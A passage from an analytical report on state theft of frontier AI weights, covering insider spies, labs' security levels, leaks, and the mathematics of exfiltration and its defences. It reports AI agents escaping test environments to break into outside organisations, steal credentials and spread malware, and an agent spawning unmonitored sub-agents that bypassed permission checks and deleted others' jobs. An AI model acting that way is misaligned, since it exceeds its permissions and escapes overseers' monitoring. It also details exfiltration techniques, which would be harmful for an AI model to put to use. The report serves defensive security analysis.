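| Iran | OC3 to OC4 | attacks on weakly defended targets | strong |

Estimates differ partly because both rankings also credit a country for its defences and wider digital policy, which don't help it steal model weights. Secrecy distorts the rankings too. Vietnam made the Belfer Center's top ten and Israel did not, though few specialists would believe that Israel's hackers are weaker. A government with a modest intelligence service can also hire contractors or license commercial spyware, and there is no agreed way to grade the resulting capability.

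The line between OC4 and OC5 is the hardest to draw, because states keep secret the equipment and access that an OC5 operation needs. US figures give some idea of the scale. RAND cites press reports that US agencies ran 231 cyber operations in 2011, and notes that the Defense Department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for such operations in 2020. No other state has published comparable figures. One of the workshop polls that Dean used found strong agreement that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, but respondents may have been thinking only of China, so the poll doesn't show how many states could do it.

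### Capacity and motive

Most of the states at OC4 are American allies. Britain, Australia and Canada share intelligence with the United States every day, and their governments can buy or negotiate access to American models. The damage from being caught stealing one could far outweigh the model's value to them. If only hostile states tried, the likely thieves would be China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

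Allies do spy on each other. Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst, went to prison in the 1980s for passing large numbers of secret documents to Israel. An ally would have more reason to steal model weights if Washington limited its legal access to the most capable models, or if the ally feared that Washington might. An estimate for the next few years can reasonably give allies a low probability of attempting theft, but not zero.

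### Recruiting, coercing and planting staff

A service can also use an insider. It can recruit an employee with money, flattery or an appeal to their beliefs, coerce one through threats or blackmail, or get its own agent hired.

The case of Xu Yanjun shows how recruitment works. In 2017 Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, invited a GE Aviation engineer to give a paid talk in China, using a false name and a university as cover. Once the engineer was home, Xu asked for technical details, then for a list of the files on his work laptop, and arranged to meet him in Europe. By then the engineer was cooperating with the FBI. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018, and an American court sentenced him to 20 years in 2022. Each request was slightly larger than the last, so the engineer could have given away a lot before admitting to himself that he was spying.

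Weaker services can also recruit insiders. Saudi Arabia, which is in neither of the groups above, paid Twitter employees in 2014 and 2015 to look up its critics' accounts, and a jury convicted one of the employees in 2022. Saudi Arabia needed no special hacking skill, because the employees already had access.

Coercion is harder to document because victims who give in have good reason to stay silent. The obvious way for a service to pressure an employee is through relatives in its own country, and Chinese law obliges citizens to support state intelligence work. Neither fact shows how often such pressure succeeds. Counting employees by nationality, as two senators asked AI companies to do in April 2026, would miss spies like those at Los Alamos in the 1940s, several of whom were American-born.

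North Korea is the clearest case of a state placing its own people in companies. The U.S. Intelligence Community reports that it uses IT workers with falsified credentials to get jobs at unwitting companies, and that its growing use of insiders threatens targets with stronger defences. In 2024, RAND's experts thought that only actors at OC4 or above could feasibly place a spy as a job candidate, but North Korea, a poor state, has since done it many times. Most of those jobs are remote and fairly junior, though, and a new remote contractor is unlikely to get access to a laboratory's weights.

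### How many insiders a service might have

In his forecast, Dean assumes that about 0.5 per cent of privileged employees at the leading American AI company are actively leaking sensitive information to the other side, as spies or under coercion. He assumes this share rises to 1 per cent in 2026. He bases the starting rate on the 1,000 most important employees of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

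Historians have identified five Soviet sources with technical access inside the Manhattan Project: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass, Oscar Seborer and George Koval. If all five count among the top 1,000, the arithmetic is correct, since five in 1,000 is 0.5 per cent. But Greenglass was a machinist, and Seborer and Koval held technical posts well below the leading scientists. If only the physicists Fuchs and Hall belonged to the top 1,000, the rate falls to 0.2 per cent. Five spies were 0.004 per cent of the project's whole workforce at its peak of about 125,000.

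There may also have been more than five spies, since Seborer's name became public only in 2019, more than 70 years after the war. AI companies may have fewer volunteers, because Fuchs and Hall came forward out of sympathy with a country that was then an American ally, and few AI researchers today are likely to feel that way about the Chinese government. But AI companies also do much less to guard against spies than the Manhattan Project, which vetted its staff, opened their mail and kept its scientists on guarded sites.

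Known cases of Americans spying give a far lower figure. They number in the low hundreds since the 1940s, out of many millions of people who have held security clearances, a rate well below 0.01 per cent. That rate leaves out spies nobody caught and includes many people whose secrets no foreign service wanted, so it is surely too low for a laboratory that several services are trying to infiltrate.

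Dean expects about 2,000 people to have privileged access in 2026, so his 1 per cent rate implies that 20 people at one company would be leaking to one country at the same time. That is four times the number of known Soviet sources in the whole Manhattan Project. It is possible, but no public evidence supports it.

The table gives the chance that at least one person with access is compromised, assuming each person's chance is the same and independent of the others'. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a number of people in the low tens, which the group of 30 represents.

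| Share of staff compromised | 2,000 people with access | 200 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | almost certain | 87% | 26% |
| 0.5 per cent | almost certain | 63% | 14% |
| 0.1 per cent | 86% | 18% | 3% |
| 0.01 per cent | 18% | 2% | 0.3% |

A laboratory with 2,000 people should assume it has a spy even if Dean's peak rate is ten times too high. If it has only 30 people, the chance of a spy depends heavily on the actual rate and on how carefully the laboratory vets them.

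Dean's definition concerns algorithmic secrets. An employee who can pass on a team's recent discoveries may have no way to copy several terabytes of weights. A compromised employee is more likely to help steal weights by supplying a password, describing the defences or plugging in a device. That helps a service that can carry out the rest of the theft, so insiders may help China and Russia more than less capable states.

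### Whether AI lifts the weaker services

AI models can now do some of the skilled work that used to separate strong intelligence services from weak ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests this partly with "capture the flag" exercises, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden answer. No model could complete its expert-level puzzles before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved 73 per cent of them in tests published in April 2026.

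Each puzzle tests one skill, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model must link many steps into a complete attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and completed another, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model already had access when it started.

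In December 2026 AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a much harder range, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models, from OpenAI, took administrative control of the research systems in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The range took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The $10,000 budget of an OC2 operation would pay for about 59 such runs.

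The test left out much of what protects a real company. No human defenders watched the network, AISI had switched off one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems more easily than the designers intended. The models also ran without the safeguards that normally block such requests. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence authority, cautioned that the result isn't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The models only had to recover one administrator's password data, a much smaller task than copying out terabytes unnoticed.

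Evidence from people using AI is weaker. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* gave half of its participants AI tools and compared the two halves on three complete attacks. The differences were generally too small to be statistically significant, and nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI. The study used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so it provides little evidence about models that can carry out such attacks alone.

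Real operations fall somewhere in between. In September 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's models against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. A year later, Anthropic argued that AI had collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state services and individuals. Martin describes one of its cases, in which a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates in Hunan found several zero-days in a major security product. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and does not claim they are typical. Still, RAND's 2024 scores for finding a zero-day put OC3 close behind OC4, and students using a chatbot now seem to be closing the rest of that gap.

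The larger gaps in RAND's scores are in getting into guarded buildings, reaching isolated networks and planting weaknesses in products. AI helps little with the first and hasn't yet been shown to be capable of the other two. It may raise Iran, India or a wealthy state with a small service to OC4 in hacking alone, which would be enough to steal from a laboratory whose weak point is its software. To reach OC5, any of them would need the people and secret access that the leading services built up over decades.

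A weak service also needs access to an AI model without being cut off by the developer, as Anthropic cut off the Russian group. Developers can't cut off access to open-weight models once they are downloaded, but in AISI's 2025 evaluations of cyber skills these models trailed the frontier by six to ten months. The gap had narrowed by early 2026. If that lag held, any government could download a model as capable as the Zero Energy models by the second half of 2027. AISI warned that the earlier pattern might not predict whether open models would match the latest jumps.

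The strongest services also get these tools, and have more experts to direct them. With the same staff, China's hackers could try many more routes into a laboratory each year. In the short run, AI may therefore do more to increase attempts by states already at OC4 than to add new states to the list.

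## How well the laboratories are protected now

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level at which a company can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders but not most state operations. If the ratings are right, every state that can mount an OC4 operation, perhaps a dozen or more, has a realistic chance of stealing weights from both companies. The newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report independently, according to Daily Sabah, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' requests for comment.

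Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* also quotes two former officials by name. Brianna Rosen, who served on the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security practices, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well below what they would need against a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the laboratories could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". Rosen may have seen the same reviews as the unnamed sources, so her statement may not be independent confirmation.

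Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The complaint is fair, because an outsider can read a company's policies and interview former staff but can't test whether its access controls work. Better access could move the rating either way, since companies publicise neither their gaps nor their defences. In the published accounts of its reply, Anthropic pointed to its large investments in protecting weights but did not claim a higher rating.

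The reasons given for weak protection are mostly commercial. Security specialists blamed cost, competitive pressure and a lack of government involvement, according to a Taiwanese account of the newspaper's report, 聯合新聞網's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*. Rosen, who now directs research at an AI policy think tank, said that tighter security would slow the companies' work and have a real economic cost. A company that tightens security alone loses ground to its rivals, while a successful theft would harm many people besides the company.

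### What Anthropic's own documents concede

Much of the public evidence concerns Anthropic, because it publishes periodic reports on the risks of its models. It calls the protections for its strongest models AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is a different standard from RAND's SL3. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said ASL-3 aims to provide high protection against most attackers who try to steal weights. It excluded state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders".

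Anthropic defines "sophisticated insiders" as people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The term covers more people than it seems to, because it includes engineers who have the right permissions but no particular skill at deception. Since the definition depends on access, it would exclude even a highly skilled spy in the marketing department who had none.

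| Attacker | Should an SL3 company likely withstand it? | Does ASL-3 aim to? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal syndicate or industrial spies | yes | yes |
| Employee who cannot get access to systems that process the weights | yes | yes |
| Employee who has such access or can request it | yes | no |
| The ten or so strongest non-state groups | no | no |
| State programme aimed at the company | no | no |

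Anthropic claims less protection against insiders than RAND's definition of SL3 requires. This gap fits the reported rating of "at or just below" SL3 and doesn't depend on what the reviewers could see. Anthropic may still have defences against insiders without claiming that they would hold.

Anthropic kept these exclusions in its next Risk Report, published in August 2026. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor any other frontier developer meets the standard for protection against nation-state attackers with novel chains of zero-days. The admission is credible for Anthropic itself, which had nothing to gain by understating its own security. It is weaker evidence about the other developers, because Anthropic cannot inspect their systems and looks better if they are no safer.

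The February document lists ten security controls. Several make it harder for an intruder to get in. Staff log in with hardware keys that don't work on fake login pages, only approved company devices can reach systems that contain weights, and those devices run only approved software. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and a password or token stolen from an employee should not work from the thief's own network. Others hinder an intruder who is already inside. A second employee must approve access to the weights, cloud rules block anyone from saving them outside the company's perimeter, and upload limits slow the copying.

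A second person's approval is an SL3 measure. SL4 would require hardware-enforced upload limits and confidential computing. Anthropic describes its upload limits as network-level restrictions, and confidential computing is not among the ten controls listed. The list covers notable measures and may be incomplete, but it is much closer to SL3 with some additions than to SL4.

It is hard to tell how well the controls work. In the August version, Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six, as rud.is pointed out. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have asked for an external review of the document but did not, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The redactions are sensible, since a list of weaknesses would help a thief, but they leave outsiders to take the company's word.

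Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent. Its models run on new computing capacity from several providers, some with less mature security than others, so attackers have more places to try. AI also improves attackers' skills faster than companies improve their defences. Stricter identity checks on customers, and measures that make it harder to copy a model through its outputs, give a government that wants the model without safeguards more reason to steal the weights. thezvi notes that the August report covers an unreleased "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Anthropic's best product at the time, Mythos 5, and meant only for use inside the company. A foreign intelligence service may be able to get it only by breaking in or recruiting an insider.

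### What the companies promise

Anthropic's commitments on state attackers have weakened over time. Under an early version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to its models' abilities, Anthropic expected to need security against weight theft by state-level adversaries once its models could greatly accelerate AI research. In May 2025 it narrowed the scope of ASL-3, which had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect the same month and described the measures as protection against non-state threat actors.

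The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could automate AI research or help a well-resourced team develop new biological weapons. This is now a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone. Its firm commitment on theft is to maintain or improve ASL-3 security and to research stronger defences. Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped to install strong protections while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. That worry is reasonable for development but applies less well to theft, because stronger security at one company removes one target even if its rivals do nothing.

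The other leading companies disclose less that outsiders can check. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised security controls at a "High" standard for models with dangerous abilities. The framework listed controls such as layered defences, access management and audits, but did not tie them to a RAND level. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had moved some of its technology onto offline computers, added fingerprint checks and blocked internet connections that staff had not specifically approved. These are serious measures against the routes a thief would use, but the reviewers evidently do not rate the company above SL3.

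Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 refers directly to RAND's scale. It recommended protection at about SL2 for models that could seriously help with weapons or cyber attacks, and at about SL3 or SL4 for models that could accelerate or automate AI research. The company added that such protection does little good unless other developers adopt it. xAI claimed in August 2025 that its security was enough to keep a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. Like ASL-3, this does not extend to states. Meta's framework of February 2025 promised to guard models in its two highest risk categories against hacking and exfiltration, but for the highest category only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta has published the weights of many of its models, so these promises matter only for models whose weights it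 has not released.

These are policies from different years, and companies revise them often. Google, Meta and xAI have no public ratings comparable to those reported for OpenAI and Anthropic. Google has perhaps the longest experience of defending itself against states, because it redesigned its internal security after Chinese hackers broke into its network in 2009. Lisa Thiergart, who leads a group that works on designs for SL5, has put the frontier laboratories between SL2 and SL3. An intelligence service needs to steal from only one laboratory, so the least protected one matters more than the average.

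### People with access

In several of the known cases, the people who took or exposed an AI company's secrets already had permission to use them. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods, flaws at the company would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He did not claim that anyone had done so. He left in 2024, and OpenAI has tightened its security since, but by his account an intelligence service with one source among those engineers could have obtained the weights during those periods.

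Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed the best-documented theft of AI secrets. Prosecutors alleged that he began copying confidential files in May 2022 and took more than a thousand. He pasted their contents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to his personal account, which helped him avoid Google's detection systems. Meanwhile he was negotiating with one Chinese start-up and founding another. Google found out only in late 2023. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

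The stolen files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a machine for training models. Prosecutors did not charge Ding with taking weights, and his method would have suited them badly, because he copied documents into a notes application, which could not hold a file of several terabytes. But Google had strong security by industry standards, and one engineer with an ordinary laptop got past it for more than a year.

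Departing employees have led to other disputes. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models. xAI's public allegations concerned technical information, not weights, and the dispute involved two American companies. But the case is typical of a wider problem for laboratories, because researchers change employers often and it is hard to tell which employees are stealing information and which are only preparing to resign.

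Two leaks involved model weights. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and Meta couldn't recall them. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded an unfamiliar model to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, said it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, leaked by an overenthusiastic employee of an early customer.

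The Meta and Mistral leaks did not require anyone to break into the developers' systems, because both companies had already given the files to outsiders. Neither model was the best of its time. A company can prevent this kind of leak of its strongest weights by never letting them leave its control. Today's frontier companies mostly don't give their weights to outsiders, though they still depend on cloud providers to run them.

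### Intruders and unreleased models

A hacker got into OpenAI's internal forum in 2023 and read discussions about the company's technology. The forum was separate from the company's other systems, and the hacker obtained no logins for them, according to SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, which relays a New York Times report. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer data. Its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI, criticised its security and warned that it left the company open to larger intrusions by states. OpenAI later dismissed him and said it was for leaking, but he called the dismissal political.

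The public learned of the intrusion only in July 2024, more than a year after it happened. No weights left the company. Still, engineers' conversations are useful to an intelligence service planning a second, more ambitious operation, because they may reveal who works on what, which systems hold the weights and where those systems are weak.

In 2026 outsiders gained access to unreleased models, or information about them, on at least two occasions. According to vibecodehq's *Anthropic's Reported 'Mythos' Leak Exposed an Unreleased Model*, Fortune reported in March that Anthropic had left draft material about Mythos, a model it had not yet announced, in cloud storage that anyone could open. The material described the model's abilities but did not include the model itself.

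The April incident was more serious. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. The key worked for several models, including Mythos Preview, which was reachable for roughly two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had reached weights or customer data, according to rud.is's account of the August document. The key let the contractors query the model but not copy its weights, so they could no longer use it once Anthropic acted. The incident shows that attackers can get around a laboratory's own staff and systems by going through a supplier.

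The companies' own models also exposed weaknesses that summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then audited 141,006 runs of its own security tests, in which its models were supposed to have no internet access. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that the models did have access in a handful of runs. The models broke into outside organisations, stole login credentials from two and a database from one, and distributed malicious software. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the internet access to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment.

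No one stole anything from Anthropic in these incidents, and companies don't store their weights in test environments. But the breaches went back to April and Anthropic didn't discover them until late July, so for about three months data could travel between the internet and machines the company believed were isolated. Protecting the weights also depends on noticing network connections that shouldn't exist. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said many in cybersecurity would see the lapse as sloppy.

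An accident at Anthropic also raises doubt about whether a laboratory would notice a theft. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of linked computers (a cluster) with very sensitive resources. The agent started others that skipped the usual permission checks, and the company's automated monitoring covered none of them. One deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs, which is how Anthropic found out. A spy who only copied files would have given no such warning. Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have blocked the agents, though its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or every use of its sensitive clusters.

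### Data centres

Weights must be in a data centre whenever the model is running, so thieves could reach them through its buildings, suppliers or staff. In April 2025 Gladstone AI, a small American company that advises the government on AI risks, published *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study of how China might interfere with American AI development. The company's founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, interviewed people from the laboratories, data-centre builders and former intelligence and special-forces officers. They concluded that every leading American data centre was vulnerable to Chinese spying or sabotage. They cited the industry's dependence on parts made in China, which could be tampered with before they arrive, and complaints from former OpenAI staff that OpenAI had left reported security flaws unfixed for a long time. OpenAI called the claims outdated.

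The argument about buildings and parts rests on expert opinion about what an attacker could do, with no example of stolen weights. Sabotage is also easier than theft, because an attacker can shut down a data centre by damaging its power or cooling equipment, which doesn't hold the weights. The study is therefore better evidence that a determined state could get into the building or its supply chain than that it could steal the model.

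### The record of confirmed thefts

Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025, and no incident that came to light in 2026 changes that. The closest cases are the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, which surfaced quickly because the people responsible posted the files online. An intelligence service would keep a theft secret, because a developer that learned of it would close the route used and perhaps find the source who had helped.

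The public record is good evidence about leaks and criminal thefts. If a current frontier model had leaked onto the internet, developers around the world would be running it. If criminals had stolen one for ransom or sale, they would have had to contact the victim or a buyer, and someone would probably have talked. A state would not have to expose its theft in either way, and RAND's experts said that most of the strong state attacks they knew of had stayed secret.

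Suppose, for illustration, that each state theft of weights had a 20 per cent chance of becoming public by now. The chance that none had become public would be 80 per cent after one theft, about 33 per cent after five and about 11 per cent after ten. The absence of public cases is therefore fairly good evidence against widespread theft but weak evidence against one or two thefts. Someone who initially put the chance of a single theft at 30 per cent should now put it at about 26 per cent.

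There has also been little time to discover intrusions. Frontier models became an obvious target for foreign governments only around 2023. If an intelligence service got into a laboratory in 2024 and stayed hidden for as long as Volt Typhoon did, the laboratory might not know until the end of the decade.

There is slight, indirect evidence that Chinese companies don't have the latest American weights. If they did, they would presumably have caught up by now and would have less need to extract abilities from American models by querying them. But an intelligence service could steal a model for its own use and never tell the companies, to protect its source or because it didn't trust them to keep the secret.

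A company could also know about a theft and keep it from the public, as OpenAI did for over a year with the intrusion into its forum. The law requires disclosure only in some cases. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would probably not have to report that a foreign service had copied a model and used it quietly for espionage.

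## How long it takes to copy the weights out

An intruder who has reached the weights still has to copy several terabytes out of the laboratory. A stolen password is small enough to send out in a moment, but copying the weights quietly may take days or months. In that time, the defenders may notice the theft or the model may go out of date.

### Time and the chance of detection

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, describe such a theft with two short formulas. They assume that the attacker already controls a server that answers customers' requests and can read the weights there, but can't physically touch the machine. The company inspects its outgoing traffic, so the attacker must pass the weights off as ordinary answers. The number of days this takes is

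$$T = \frac{\text{amount of data to move}}{\text{amount that can leave unnoticed each day}}$$

If the company has the same chance *p* of catching the attacker on each day, the chance that the whole file gets out is

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-p)^T$$

Copying out a two-terabyte file over 60 days requires sending about 3 megabits a second, less than a high-definition video stream needs. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that a group of 72 GPUs answering requests sends out roughly 1.4 megabytes of text a second, so the stolen data would equal about a quarter of one group's normal output. If the chance of detection is 1 per cent a day, the 60-day copy would finish undetected about 55 per cent of the time. If the thief could shrink the file to a tenth of its size and send it at the same speed, the copy would take six days and finish undetected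 about 94 per cent of the time.

| Daily chance of detection | 6-day copy succeeds | 60-day copy succeeds | 180-day copy succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% | 84% |
| 1% | 94% | 55% | 16% |
| 5% | 74% | 5% | about 0.01% |

Nobody outside the laboratories knows the right value of *p*, the daily chance of detection. Brown and colleagues use 0.1 per cent and call the value highly situational. At that rate, an intruder would keep access for five years, as Volt Typhoon did, about one time in six. At 1 per cent, it would almost never happen. But Volt Typhoon is famous partly because it lasted so long, and it wasn't moving terabytes. A laboratory that tracks all the data leaving its servers should be much more likely than a water company to detect an intruder.

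The formula also uses a fixed daily chance of detection, *p*, although a thief who sends more data each day is easier to spot. If *p* rose in proportion to the copying speed, a thief who copied the same two terabytes in six days instead of 60 would face a 10 per cent chance of detection each day and succeed about 53 per cent of the time, no better than with the slower copy. A smaller file would still improve the thief's chances.

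### How much can leave unnoticed

How much data an attacker can copy out each day depends heavily on what the company sells. Brown and colleagues imagine a service with 100 million daily users and a 3.6-terabyte model with 1.8 trillion parameters. They assume the attacker can control at most 0.2 per cent of the accounts without raising suspicion, and can use at most a tenth of the data those accounts receive. The table uses these upper limits, so its times are the shortest their assumptions allow.

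| What an average user receives each day | Full file | File 32 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| the text and one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| the text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 to 5 hours |
| all of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The thief in the 60-day example moves 33 gigabytes a day, more than 50 times what this text-only service would allow. Large weights therefore protect a company that serves only text much better than one whose servers also send out speech or video. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the systems that produce images and sound, with a limited connection between them, so that the language model's servers send out only text.

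### Shrinking the file

Engineers routinely shrink models two- to fourfold to cut running costs. A thief can shrink them further, because it can then repair some of the damage with a little extra training on its own chips. Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters. The original scored 56.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. After compression and repair, it scored 54.9 per cent. They describe the compression as sixteenfold, though their figures of 16 bits per parameter before and 1.15 after make it nearer fourteenfold. The repair needed only about 0.01 per cent as much text as the original training. A model with random starting weights scored no better than guessing after the same repair training, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

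The results for a model with 7 billion parameters were much worse. Its score fell from 70.5 to 65.5 per cent after roughly fivefold compression, and to 48.5 per cent after tenfold. It received only a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain part of the difference. Brown and colleagues suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for a model with 70 billion parameters, but they compared only the weights before and after compression and did not test what the compressed model could do. Larger models seemed easier to compress by this measure, but a frontier model may have more than a trillion parameters, so any figure for one is an extrapolation.

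They conclude that compression could cut a theft from months to days. That holds for the text-and-image service in the table, but only with 32-fold compression. At about 28-fold, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. That loss might be too large for a state that needs a model near the frontier, and a multiple-choice test doesn't show whether a repaired model can still carry out a long cyber operation. Defenders should plan for sixteenfold compression, since a small model survived something close to it, but 160-fold is still a conjecture.

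### Upload limits

An upload limit slows the theft. *Prevent Exfiltration*, part of a draft security standard for SL5, calls for hardware that physically caps the outgoing data rate, so that the limit holds even if every detection system fails. The guidance assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to be sent out. If it isn't, a cap high enough to serve customers would also let a thief copy the weights out quickly.

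In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research in 2024, Ryan Greenblatt argued that this assumption probably holds for a company's best model. He started from the scaling rules of the time, under which developers trained a model on about 20 tokens for each parameter. If customers wanted vastly more output than that, the company would do better to spend more on training a stronger model. He therefore expected the text a model produces over its lifetime to be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights, and possibly smaller. Greenblatt, who said he wasn't a security expert, gave a 25 per cent chance that upload limits could cheaply guarantee that nobody could steal the weights without getting past the data centre's physical security, and a 60 per cent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

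A cap on outgoing data would work less well for the service Brown and colleagues imagine. Its 100 million users would receive about three terabytes of plain text a day, nearly the size of the model, and about 150 times its size over six months. Even if the cap exactly matched normal traffic, a thief could copy out the whole model in that time using less than 1% of the allowance.

Companies can also compress the text they send out. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size without losing a word. When a model first rewrote its answers to mathematics problems more briefly, they shrank to about 3 per cent of their original size. At that rate, the imagined service's three terabytes a day would fall below 100 gigabytes. A thief who could use 1 per cent of that traffic would need more than seven months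 to remove the 3.6-terabyte model, even after compressing it sixteenfold.

In their most extreme method, the strong model sends only yes-or-no answers. A weaker model, whose theft the company could tolerate, drafts an answer and then puts ten questions to the strong one. On harder tests, this corrected 7 to 38 per cent of the problems that the weak model had got wrong and the strong one could solve. Much of the gain came from the weak model checking its own work, and the strong model had the correct answers when it replied, which would be impossible in a real service. If a company used this method for its frontier model, customers would lose much of what they pay for.

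Limits on outgoing data are well suited to models that a company uses only internally. If 2,000 employees each received ten pages of text a day, the total would be about 60 megabytes, and a thief who captured all of it would need about 90 years to collect two terabytes. If each employee received a thousand times as much, as they might when AI agents write code for them, the same theft would take about 33 days. Greenblatt proposed placing researchers' machines beside the model and limiting the data that leaves both, so that heavy internal use would not require a higher limit.

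A limit set in software is weaker than one built into the cable or the hardware, because an intruder who controls the network equipment may be able to raise it. Companies also have good reasons to move weights, for example when a new data centre begins to serve a model. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests of a different use for such limits, answering requests took less than one megabyte a second, but loading the model took more. Any exception for loading and moving weights is an obvious target for an attacker.

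### Checking the answers

A company can also check whether its servers are sending out what the model should have produced. Given the same request, weights and random numbers, a model gives almost the same answer each time, with small differences caused by rounding. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the company logs every request and answer, and a separate server recomputes a random sample. A thief who alters answers to carry stolen data creates differences that rounding wouldn't cause.

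Tests of the scheme used four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters and 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest model, a thief who stayed within the range of honest differences could use less than 0.5 per cent of the outgoing information, which slows the theft at least 200-fold. Copying out a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. If a state needs a model no more than nine months behind the frontier, that delay would leave it less than three months of use.

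The calculation assumes the weights cannot be compressed. If a thief shrank the file sixteenfold, the 200 days would fall to about 13. But the 0.5 per cent is an upper limit for a thief who avoids detection, and a real one would probably manage less. That limit could be higher for models as large as today's frontier models, or for requests chosen to produce many rounding differences, and the experiments covered neither.

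The published rate of false alarms is also unclear. Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another. If the rate applies to each token, a 500-token answer containing no stolen data would trigger about five false alarms at 1 per cent, while at 0.01 per cent only about one such answer in 20 would trigger any. The higher rate would overwhelm a security team unless it combined the alarms from many answers.

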